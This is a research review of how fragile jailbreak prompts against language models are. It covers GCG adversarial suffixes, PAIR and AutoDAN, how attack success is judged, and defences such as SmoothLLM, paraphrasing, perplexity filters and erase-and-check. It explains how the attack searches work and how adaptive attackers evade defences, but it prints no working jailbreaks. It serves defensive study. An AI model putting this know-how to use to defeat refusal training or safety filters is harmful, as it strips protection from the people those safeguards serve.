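# How fragile successful jailbreak prompts are, and what this shows about refusal in language models

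## What is a jailbreak, and what would it mean for one to be fragile?

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model comply with a harmful request that it would refuse if asked plainly. Companies train chat models to refuse requests for help with violence, fraud and the like, and people have looked for ways around that training almost since the first chat models were released. Some jailbreaks are written in ordinary English. Others are strings of gibberish found by computer search, and many of these stop working if a few characters change. This fragility is fairly easy to measure but harder to interpret, because it could mean that refusal is reliable except on a few unusual prompts, or that refusal is so weak that such prompts can be found wherever anyone looks.

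### From prompt to answer

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, and the model turns each one into a list of numbers. These numbers pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates the numbers for each token using that token and the ones before it. The numbers computed in the layers are the model's activations. From the last token's final activations, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. When the temperature is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures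 it picks unlikely tokens more often.

A typo that a reader would barely notice can change how the tokenizer splits a word, which gives the model a rather different input.

Chat models also receive a chat template, a set of fixed tokens that the software adds around each message to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The tokens between the user's message and the answer are the same for every request. The model processes them after reading the whole request and before producing a word, and much of the processing behind refusal seems to happen there. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety decisions of various chat models rely too heavily on information gathered at these tokens, and linked that reliance to the models' weakness against jailbreaks. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi,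 Obeso and colleagues, 2024) measured the "refusal direction" at these tokens too, as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts.

### How models learn to refuse

Pretraining only teaches a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text. The model is then trained to refuse, usually in two stages.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts together with the answers they want, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. The training minimises the sum of −log p(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer) over the tokens of each target answer. If some of the prompts are harmful and their target answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which a data mix with roughly 5% refusals was often enough to get safe answers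 to about 95% of toxic prompts.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, pushing it towards the one developers label as better. The technical report for an open Nvidia model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes two kinds of pair. For a harmful prompt, the better answer is safe and the worse one is harmful, obtained partly by jailbreaking a model. For a harmless prompt, the worse answer is a needless refusal. Developers need the second kind because, according to *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the same instruction tuning that lowers attack success also makes models refuse more harmless prompts. In that project's preference data for the open model Apertus, 53,184 of 58,272 pairs concern harmless prompts, since the fine-tuned model never complied with most of the harmful ones and so supplied no bad answer to compare. Developers therefore have reasons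 not to make models refuse as much as possible.

Some recent training deliberately blurs the boundary between refusing and complying, which makes it harder to say when a jailbreak has worked. OpenAI's method for GPT-5, set out in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and rewards whatever safe help the model can still give, so the model often gives a partial answer.

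### Suffixes and stories

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) sorts attacks by how they are made. Some use a second model to refine the prompt over several rounds, some hide the request in an encoding, and some attach a string computed by an optimiser. For questions about fragility, the most important contrast is between optimised strings and ordinary language.

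An adversarial suffix is a string that a program finds by search and appends to a harmful request to make a compliant answer more probable. Most studies use a 2023 search method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The suffix is usually nonsense to a reader, and the basic search objective does not reward suffixes for being readable or for still working after an edit.

A natural-language jailbreak consists of sentences. It may give the model a role to play, set the request inside a story, or argue that the request is legitimate. Both people and language models write these jailbreaks. They appear to work because of what they mean, so a paraphrase should work too, though that is a guess until tested.

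### Counting successes

Researchers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate counts the goals an attacker achieves, not the individual attempts that succeed. If an attacker tries a request fifty times and succeeds once, that request usually counts as a full success.

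A person or a program also has to judge each answer. Early studies searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success. This method is easy to run and reproduce, but it counts gibberish as a success. Other studies use a classifier, a model trained to label text as harmful or safe. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes how general-purpose classifiers can misjudge answers that are foul-mouthed but useless, or polite but dangerous.

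Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that also asks whether the answer would be of any use. A language model reads the original request and the response, marks whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

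so a refusal scores zero, and so does a willing answer with nothing in it. They compared this judge with human ratings of 1,361 responses. Phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.484 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is an enormous error; StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.012. A classifier trained for the purpose, from the HarmBench benchmark, did about as well at 0.013. In Mu's comparison of six judges on 400 human-labelled responses, StrongREJECT agreed with people 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. A newer judge called JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions, reached 92.3%. The makers of JADES also built that dataset, but it came first on a second dataset from another group as well.

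In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice can matter. They tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages, using 50 requests on each of three small open models, for 150 cases in total. Their judges gave the following counts.

| Judge | Successes out of 150 | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 144 | 96.0% |
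| Fine-tuned classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Language model following StrongREJECT's criteria | 4 | 2.7% |

Nguyen and colleagues reviewed the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The StrongREJECT criteria are not always stricter than the classifier, though. An attack that wraps requests in layered fiction had 56 successes under the StrongREJECT criteria and none according to the classifier. The researchers had no human labels for these responses, so the counts show that the judges disagree but not which is right in each case.

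Souly and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that best overcome refusal also tend to make answers worse, even on a model whose safety training had been removed. So when an edit lowers a jailbreak's success rate, the model may have started refusing again, or it may have kept complying but given a poorer answer. Phrase matching can detect only the return of refusal, while StrongREJECT scores fall in both cases. Judge errors also limit how low the measured ASR can fall. Chouldechova and colleagues show that if the true success rate is α, and a judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly passes a share f of failures, the expected ASR is tα + f(1 − α). With f at 0.2, an attack that an edit has made completely ineffective would still have an expected ASR of 20%.

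### Why one answer is a poor measure

Chance affects each answer, so a model can refuse a prompt on one try and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests without jailbreaks, sending each request twenty times at various temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not always get the same type of response (refusal, partial compliance or compliance). For Llama 3.1 8B, the label for a single answer matched the overall label from all the samples 92.5% of the time. The variation was concentrated in borderline requests. Responses varied for 89% of the copyright-related requests and none of the self-harm ones.

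Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same 50 plain requests, with no jailbreak. With one answer per request, there were no successes by any of their judges. With 100 answers per request, there was at least one success for every request by phrase matching, for 80% by the classifier and for 50% by the StrongREJECT criteria; an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. They hypothesize that refusal training may make harmful answers less likely instead of excluding them. The evidence comes from one small model from 2023, but it still counts against the view that refusal is reliable except on a few specific prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues got a similar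 result by sampling 50 answers to each plain request at a high temperature. Their success rate on the same model was 83%, not far below the 88% that Chu and colleagues had reported for the best jailbreak in a large comparison, though with a different judge.

Suppose a jailbreak works on 60% of samples. A researcher tries it once and it works, then deletes a comma, tries again and gets a refusal. That refusal had a 40% chance of appearing even if the comma made no difference, so a sound test of fragility needs repeated samples of both the original prompt and the edited one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, draw ten answers per prompt and record the mean score, which they call strength, and the highest score, which they call success. The mean is more informative for measuring fragility, since it can fall a lot while the best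 of the ten answers stays just as harmful.

### Fragile to what?

Fragility is how quickly an attack's success rate falls as the change to the prompt (the perturbation) grows. There are several kinds of perturbation, and they test different properties.

The most literal test of fragility is to change the jailbreak's text by swapping characters or rewording sentences. A researcher can instead keep the jailbreak the same and attach it to a different harmful request. A suffix's universality is the share of requests on which it works on one model. A researcher can also change the earlier conversation or the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model. Finally, a researcher can send the whole prompt unchanged to another model. If it works there, it is usually said to transfer.

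A jailbreak may pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a suffix could stop working when one character changes, yet work on hundreds of requests when copied exactly. Calling such a suffix "fragile" or "robust" without naming the test tells the reader very little.

### What fragility might reveal

If a suffix stops working after a tiny edit, it may be an isolated defect in a model that refuses harmful requests almost everywhere else. Refusal would then be sound for practical purposes, and slightly scrambling each incoming prompt might be enough to restore it. But it is also possible that every refused request has a similar suffix close by. Refusal would then offer little protection, because an attacker needs only one suffix that works, even if a tiny edit would break it.

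The rarity of successful prompts doesn't by itself show how fragile they are. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different ten-token suffixes. If only one in 10^30 of them worked, nobody would find one by typing at random, but a search would still have 10^20 to find. Fragility also depends on a prompt's margin, which is how far it lies past the point where the model switches from refusing to complying. A search that stops at its first success may find a prompt with so little margin that a small change makes the model refuse again, even if other prompts have larger margins.

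The terms "thin" and "deep" also need defining, because researchers use them for at least three properties of refusal. One is how far into an answer the model can still refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measures this depth by the number of tokens the model has already written. A model whose refusal is deep in this sense can stop a harmful answer after starting it. Ordinary fine-tuning data do little to train this ability if all the refusals in them start at the first word.

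Another is how widely refusal is spread through the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three open models and found that the method changes how a model computes refusal internally. No method combined refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, undiminished general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct.

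Depth can also mean how many kinds of wording refusal covers. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) reports different safety outcomes for requests designed to have the same meaning, depending on whether they arrive in one message or several, in one image or several, translated or not. A model could have the other kinds of depth without this one. It could compute refusal with components in every layer and break off a harmful answer halfway through a sentence, but still fail to recognise the request in Zulu.

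## How small a change breaks an optimised suffix?

Most adversarial suffixes stop working once a small share of their characters changes, partly because of how programs search for them.

### What the search rewards

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG as a way to find a suffix that makes a model start its answer by agreeing. Call the whole input x, meaning the request followed by the suffix, and let y₁ to y_H be the tokens of an opening that accepts the request. The search looks for the suffix that minimises the loss

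L(x) = −log p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce that opening and rises as the opening becomes less likely. Supervised fine-tuning minimises a loss of the same form by adjusting the model on fixed prompts, whereas GCG adjusts the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix and improves it one token at a time. Testing every possible replacement at every position would take too long, so GCG uses gradients to estimate how each replacement would change the loss. These estimates are rough because gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and replacing a token is a much larger change. GCG therefore runs the model on a random selection of the promising replacements, keeps the one that gives the lowest loss, and repeats the process from the new suffix.

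This loss measures how likely the model is to begin its reply with an agreeing opening, not whether the reply is harmful. Zou and colleagues chose the opening as the target because a request has many possible harmful answers, and a search for one exact answer would ignore the others. In their experiments, a model that began by agreeing usually went on to produce the harmful content. But the loss would be just as low if the model wrote the opening and then refused or produced nonsense.

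The loss also doesn't favour suffixes that still work after an edit, so if such suffixes are rarer than fragile ones, the search will mostly find fragile ones.

### One character, several tokens

GCG picks tokens, but typos and random edits change characters. If a tokenizer has a single token for "butterfly", and one letter changes to give "buttexfly", the tokenizer has to build the word from smaller tokens, perhaps "but", "te", "xf" and "ly". This replaces one token with four and moves every later token three places along.

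A model can often work out a misspelt word from the rest of the sentence, but a nonsense suffix has no meaning to recover. Its effect seems to come from particular tokens in a particular order, and the edit has removed some of them. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *SmoothLLM*. They wanted to average GCG's gradients over several scrambled copies of a suffix, but within a few steps the copies had different numbers of tokens and the gradients no longer lined up.

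The arrangement of the edits should also matter. Suppose a suffix has 95 characters, split into 19 tokens that average five characters each. Changing ten characters scattered at random would hit about eight of those tokens, while changing ten in a row would hit two or three.

### The first measurements

Robey and colleagues describe the fragility of GCG suffixes as something nobody had observed before. They generated suffixes for two open models, Vicuna (the 13-billion-parameter version) and Llama 2 (7 billion), and altered 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters in three ways:

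- An insertion adds a random character after each chosen character.
- A swap replaces each chosen character with a random one.
- A patch replaces one unbroken run of characters.

The unedited suffixes worked on 98% of the requests to Vicuna and about 51% of those to Llama 2. Editing the suffixes cut the success rate by at least half at nearly every level of change.

How far the success rate fell at 10% is less clear, because the researchers describe the same chart in three ways. In the text they write that insertions and patches brought the rate below 1%. In the caption they give that result for swaps. In a post on the DebugML blog they claim only a tenfold drop, for insertions and swaps. According to the appendix, the bars in the chart come from runs of the defence that the paper proposes, which sends the model several altered copies of each prompt. The chart therefore doesn't give the success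 rate for a single edited suffix.

The defence, SmoothLLM, makes N copies of the incoming prompt and randomly alters q% of the characters in each. It picks characters from the whole prompt because the position of any suffix is unknown, and there may not be one. The model answers every copy, and a judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns one of them. Otherwise, it returns one of the other answers.

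The clearest figures in the paper come from the smallest version of this defence, with two copies and 10% of the characters altered.

| Model | No defence | Insertions | Swaps | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

With two copies, "more than half" means both, so the two-copy success rate puts limits on the rate for a single altered copy. On Vicuna with swaps, the attack works on both copies 13.9% of the time, so it must work on a single copy at least that often on average. It can work on a single copy at most 37% of the time, the square root of 13.9%. The true rate would be at the bottom of this range if some suffixes always survived and the others never did, and at the top if every suffix had the same chance of surviving. For Llama 2 the range is 3.1% to 17.6%.

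So one random scramble of a tenth of the characters stops most of these attacks, but on Vicuna it leaves somewhere between a seventh and a third of them working. The rates below 1% almost certainly describe votes over more copies. (The comparison isn't perfect, since the defence scrambles the request along with the suffix.)

Patches do the least damage, partly because they often miss the suffix. The average Llama 2 prompt in the study had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. A patch covering 10% of the prompt is 16 characters long and can start in 153 places. In 58 of those (38%), it changes only the request, whereas 16 scattered swaps would almost always change some of the suffix.

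### When the judge mistakes confusion for compliance

With only a few copies of the prompt, the attack sometimes succeeded more often when 20% of the characters were altered than when fewer were. Robey and colleagues traced this to their judge, which searched for stock refusal phrases. At that level of noise the request becomes unreadable, and Llama 2 would answer that the question was a string of unrelated words. The judge counted this harmless answer as a jailbreak because it contained no stock refusal. The suffixes are therefore more fragile at high noise than the published rates suggest.

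The same judge makes the starting success rates somewhat doubtful. The researchers later ran a comparison on a public benchmark with its own stored attacks and a single judge for every method, and GCG succeeded on 58% of requests for Vicuna and only 2% for Llama 2. The suffixes differed as well as the judge, so judge error doesn't explain the whole gap. The fall in success after an edit is more reliable than the starting rates, because phrase matching detects only the return of refusal, so the models really had started refusing again.

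### What the defence costs

With swaps and more than six copies, SmoothLLM brought GCG's success below 1% on both models. The defender has to generate an answer for each copy instead of only one, but this takes far fewer queries than the attack. A standard GCG run queries the model about 256,000 times to produce one suffix.

The larger drawback is for ordinary users, whose prompts get scrambled too. Robey and colleagues highlight results on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, where patches covering 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%, even with twenty copies. But patches gave the least protection. Swaps, which gave the most, lowered accuracy to 64.3% with twenty copies and 55.1% with two when applied to 5% of the characters. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 50%.

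On OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, the same swaps lowered Llama 2's score from 33.8% to 24.8%, about what guessing would score. Its original score was not far above that. In the journal version of *SmoothLLM*, Robey (2025) describes the trade-off as "small, though non-negligible", which seems to understate the effect of swaps.

The 2024 revision of the paper also proposes a fix. The program would treat a prompt as an attack only if all the scrambled copies produced jailbreaks, and would otherwise return the answer to the original prompt. The researchers report that instruction-following then returned to normal and GCG's success stayed at 2% or less. These results are hard to reconcile with the rule as printed, because a single refusal among the scrambled copies would make the program return the answer to the intact attack, which it is meant to block. Either the description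 or the measurement must differ from what the researchers did.

### A guarantee for fragile suffixes

SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee depends on a definition of fragility. A suffix is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters are changed, and works whenever fewer are. The definition keeps the suffix's length fixed, so it covers swaps and patches but not insertions.

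The derivation starts with the vote. Let α be the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies fail, and since the program alters each copy independently, the chance of that is

P(defence succeeds) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If α is 0.8 and there are three copies, the defence succeeds when all three fail, with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, or when exactly two fail, with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The total is 0.896, so the vote turns 80% protection into about 90%. With an odd number of copies, voting helps only if α is above one half. Below that, it makes the attack more likely to succeed.

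The next step is to find α from k. Suppose the prompt has m characters, m_S of them in the suffix, and the program swaps M characters chosen at random. The chance that exactly i of these fall in the suffix is

P(i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)

With an alphabet of 100 characters, a random replacement matches the original character 1% of the time, so each chosen character changes with probability 0.99. Then α, the chance that at least k characters in the suffix change, is the sum over i of P(i) times the chance that at least k of the i chosen characters change. The formula in the 2024 revision has C(M, i) where it should have C(m_S, i), so its probabilities add up to far less than 1. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) gives the correct count.

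For Llama 2, the full prompt averages 168 characters and the suffix averages 95. At these lengths, swapping 10% of the characters changes 16, about nine of them in the suffix. Swapping 5% changes eight, with four or five in the suffix. The corrected formula gives these chances of stopping the attack.

| k | One copy, 10% swapped | Ten copies, 10% swapped | One copy, 5% swapped | Ten copies, 5% swapped |
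|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 99.1% | over 99.9% | 49.9% | 62% |
| 8 | 78.0% | 99.0% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

(The 62% is above one half because the defence wins ties.)

The guarantee is strong when the program typically changes more than k characters of the suffix and nearly useless when it changes fewer. At a 5% swap rate, a suffix with k = 8 breaks only if all eight swaps land in it and each puts in a different character. More copies don't help then, because nearly all of them will still jailbreak the model. Anyone who relies on the guarantee needs to know k, which varies from one suffix to another.

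### What if fragility is a matter of degree?

Real suffixes are not k-unstable in the strict sense. The definition requires every string of the same length that differs from the suffix in at least k places to fail. A second search could well find a completely different suffix that works for the same request, and one such suffix would make the assumption false. Ignoring strings that still work after k or more changes makes the guarantee too optimistic. The definition also treats changes in fewer than k places as harmless, which makes the guarantee too pessimistic, because a single swap can sometimes ruin a suffix. Finally, it keeps the request fixed, although the defence scrambles that as well.

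Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured how success actually declines on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They found no threshold. Success fell steeply over the first few edits and then levelled off above zero, and they fitted it with an exponential curve,

ASR(i) ≈ a·e^(−bi) + c

where i is the number of altered characters and c is the success rate that remains after many edits. For GCG on Llama 2 with swaps, a is 0.292, b is 0.376 and c is 0.013. Each additional swap therefore removes about 31% of the success above the floor. According to the curve, about 4.4% of attacks still work after six swaps. With patches, each additional character removes only about 11%, and nearly 10% of attacks survive a patch of ten characters.

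They explain the shape by supposing that a suffix depends on a small set of critical characters, and that each edit has the same independent chance of hitting one. If so, the fitted curve for swaps implies that almost a third of the characters are critical, which isn't a very small set. Tokenisation may partly explain this, since changing any character in an important token can destroy the whole token.

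The shape of these curves is more trustworthy than their height. A swap and a patch are identical when no characters are altered, so the two curves for Llama 2 should start at the same rate. Instead, they start near 31% and 21%, both well below the 51% that Robey and colleagues measured. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also report that attacks generally started out weaker on Vicuna than on Llama 2, the reverse of the earlier result.

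They replace k-instability with a looser condition. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. Setting ε to zero gives the strict definition's requirement for edits of k or more characters. The new bound on α is the same chance of changing at least k characters as before, multiplied by (1 − ε). In the example above with k = 8 and 10% swapped, setting ε to 0.05 lowers the guaranteed protection from 78.0% to about 74% for one copy, and from 99.0% to about 97.7% for ten.

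That is a modest trade-off for a more believable assumption, but it depends on where ε comes from. Kumarappan and Mehrotra take it from a curve averaged over many suffixes, whereas the guarantee concerns a single suffix. A 5% average could mean that every suffix survives a scramble one time in twenty, in which case voting almost eliminates the risk. It could also mean that one suffix in twenty always survives, and then no number of copies would help. The SmoothLLM results favour something closer to the first reading, because attack success on both models fell below 1% with enough copies, and a large group of suffixes that always survive would have kept it higher.

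### Attackers who expect the scrambling

All these measurements used suffixes that were optimised without regard to scrambling. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a harder test. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs gradients, which can't be computed through random edits and a majority vote. They therefore built a stand-in for the defence that alters tokens instead of characters, and ran GCG against that. When they tried the resulting suffixes on the real SmoothLLM, they found that these did no better than ordinary suffixes.

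This is only one attempt, and the attacker practised on a different kind of noise from that used in the test. The argument about gradients applies only to attacks that need them, and some attacks search by trial and error instead.

Experience with image classifiers gives more reason for caution. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) recounts how researchers proposed filters that cleaned up an image before it reached the classifier. The filters often stopped the standard attacks until other researchers changed the attack procedure and got through. One filter had survived, though later analysis hinted that this was only because attacking it took too much computation. Jain and colleagues thought language models might be easier to defend, since GCG already needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than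 attacks on image models, and a defence that multiplied that amount would be worth having. But this argument depends on how much computation the search needed in 2023. Two years later, Kumarappan and Mehrotra still restricted their guarantee to attackers who don't adapt to the scrambled copies.

The measured fall therefore describes the suffixes that GCG tends to find, and a different search might find sturdier ones.

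### Filters that look for gibberish

Scrambling isn't the only way to exploit the oddness of optimised suffixes. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a language model and blocks anything too surprising. For a prompt of n tokens, the filter computes the average

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

and compares it with a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among a collection of plain harmful requests, so that none of those would trigger it. They also tried a version that checks the prompt in short windows, so that a long, normal request can't dilute a strange suffix. On five open models, at most 1% of the GCG prompts got past either filter.

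The filters also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions when they checked the whole prompt, and 8.9% when they checked it in windows. With one model, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues note that a service can't throw away one normal request in ten, though it could send suspicious prompts for further checks.

GCG had trouble finding suffixes that were both effective and low in perplexity when the search aimed for both. As the weight on low perplexity increased, the success rate fell below that of plain requests with no suffix. With a smaller weight, the best version succeeded on about half of the requests, and about a third of its prompts passed the windowed filter. In this test at least, lowering perplexity made the suffixes less effective, which fits the idea that GCG relies on strange combinations of tokens.

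Robey and colleagues tested several of these defences against GCG on four models, using the benchmark with stored attacks. The average success rate was 23.75% with no defence, 0.5% with a perplexity filter and 0.75% with SmoothLLM. Simply deleting every word not in a dictionary reduced the rate to 3.75%. On Vicuna this deletion reduced it from 58% to 10%, so most of the suffixes that worked on that model depended on their non-words. The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM worked less well on Vicuna against PAIR, a natural-language attack, which succeeded on 82% of requests with no defence, 81% with the filter and 47% with SmoothLLM.

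Retokenisation comes closest to isolating the role of tokens. The defender keeps every character but splits the text into different tokens, so that "butterfly" might reach the model as "butter" and "fly". If a suffix then stops working, a change in spelling can't be the reason. Jain and colleagues tested retokenisation along with paraphrasing, which rewrites the prompt in new words. In their introduction, they single out perplexity filtering and paraphrasing as promising, but not retokenisation. That suggests changing token boundaries alone is a less dependable defence, though it doesn't show that the change has no effect.

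Erase-and-check, a defence that Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, works even if suffixes aren't fragile. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has added at most d tokens to the end, one of the first d deletions leaves only the original request. The defence therefore catches the attack whenever the filter would have caught the original request alone, regardless of what the suffix contains.

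This guarantee is simpler than SmoothLLM's and doesn't involve an unknown k, but it depends on the filter and on the attacker adding no more than d tokens in the expected place. Robey and colleagues object that the computation grows with the length of the prompt, and that Kumar and colleagues didn't test the method on GCG. A harmless prompt also has to pass every check, so false alarms add up. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 checks would reject about 10% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower, since versions that differ by one token will usually get the same verdict.

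## Do jailbreaks written in ordinary language survive rewording?

Jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences usually survive rewording better than adversarial suffixes do, though many of them fail too. The size of the difference depends heavily on the test.

Random character edits aren't an entirely fair way to compare jailbreaks written as stories with nonsense suffixes. If a program replaces 10% of a text's characters, about four in ten of its five-letter words will contain an error. A person can still read most sentences in that state, so edits that break a nonsense suffix leave a story mostly readable. A fairer test would change the words and keep the meaning. That is easy with a story, but it isn't clear what a suffix means, or whether it means anything.

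### Scrambling a readable prompt

In the PAIR attack, one language model writes a jailbreak and revises it based on the target model's responses. SmoothLLM, a scrambling defence by Robey and colleagues, roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, whereas it had cut GCG's to below 1%.

The 29-fold reduction for GPT-3.5 looks like an outlier. Even if every attack had succeeded without the defense, a cut that large would leave a success rate of at most 3.4%. But when Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested SmoothLLM against PAIR on GPT-3.5 in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, success fell only from 92% to 60%. Robey co-wrote both papers, though the tests used different sets of requests.

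Some of the fall isn't specific to jailbreaks. With the same character swaps, Vicuna's score on a test of following precise, harmless instructions dropped from 46.8% to 18.7%. A model that can't follow a scrambled harmless instruction may well fail to follow a scrambled jailbreak for the same reason.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

Ji and colleagues proposed replacing the character noise with rewriting. Their defence, SemanticSmooth, has the model rewrite each incoming prompt ten times and answer every version, then takes a majority vote. They tried seven kinds of rewriting, including synonyms, paraphrase and summary, on GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN jailbreaks for 50 harmful requests, and used GPT-3.5 to judge the answers. AutoDAN starts from hand-written jailbreaks and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates candidates and keeps the best. Its prompts are readable, but the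 algorithm has chosen some of the words.

These are the success rates, in percent:

| Change to the prompt | Vicuna: GCG | Vicuna: PAIR | Vicuna: AutoDAN | Llama 2: GCG | Llama 2: PAIR | Llama 2: AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 | 86 | 76 |
| Random character swaps | 0 | 46 | 56 | 0 | 36 | 10 |
| Synonyms | 10 | 48 | 44 | 4 | 50 | 18 |
| Verbs put in the past tense | 22 | 50 | 48 | 6 | 56 | 20 |
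| Paraphrase | 12 | 40 | 52 | 0 | 48 | 10 |
| Summary | 4 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

Because of the vote, the table roughly counts the jailbreaks that survive most of their rewritings, which is a reasonable measure of fragility. If each rewritten copy of a jailbreak works 80% of the time, a ten-copy vote counts the jailbreak as successful about 97% of the time, but if each copy works 20% of the time, this falls to less than 1%. With only 50 requests, the 40% for PAIR under paraphrase could easily be anything from 28% to 54%, but even the low end is clearly above GCG's 12%.

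On Vicuna, swapping synonyms, changing the tense and paraphrasing each leave 40% to 50% of PAIR's jailbreaks working, so it doesn't seem to matter much which words change. Fewer work after being summarized, and Ji and colleagues suggest this is because a summary can cut out the fictional setting that made the model comply.

AutoDAN's prompts are readable, but that is evidently not enough to make them survive a paraphrase. The model matters too. About half of the prompts survived on Vicuna, but on Llama 2 paraphrasing cut their success rate from 76% to 10%, not much better than a suffix. Vicuna's refusals are also weaker to begin with. When Nguyen and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to 7-billion-parameter versions of both models, Vicuna complied with 24% under the StrongREJECT criteria and Llama 2 with none. Some of the jailbreaks that survived on Vicuna may therefore contain requests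 it would have answered anyway.

Ji and colleagues also ran the attacks directly against the defended models. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 64% of requests with the paraphrasing defence and 76% without it. An attacker who can see the defended model's answers apparently has little trouble finding wording that survives a paraphrase.

That second experiment also casts some doubt on the table. With no defence, both experiments should measure PAIR's success rate, yet on Llama 2 it was 86% in one and 16% in the other. The prompts behind the table were probably chosen because they had already worked, so a few might have failed on a second run even without an edit.

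### Does paraphrasing remove the attack or the request?

Paraphrasing can make a jailbreak fail by removing whatever made the model comply or by losing the harmful request. Only the first kind of failure is evidence of fragility.

Jain and colleagues provide a fairly clear answer for suffixes. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase prompts that contained GCG suffixes before passing them to three small models, and compared the results with those for the same requests sent without a suffix.

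| Model | Suffix attached | Suffix attached, then paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate to about that of plain requests. In the examples Jain and colleagues print, the harmful request remains in new words, the suffix is gone, and the model refuses.

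Alpaca is an accidental control because it refuses almost nothing. If paraphrasing had often destroyed the requests, the attack success rate on Alpaca would have dropped a lot, but it dropped by only eight points. Jain and colleagues explain the drop by noting that GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt, and Alpaca then received that refusal as its input.

The semantic smoothing results include no such control for natural-language jailbreaks. It would matter more there, because the request is often part of a story and a paraphraser could soften both. If that happened often, the 40% survival rate for PAIR on Vicuna understates how well its framings survive rewording.

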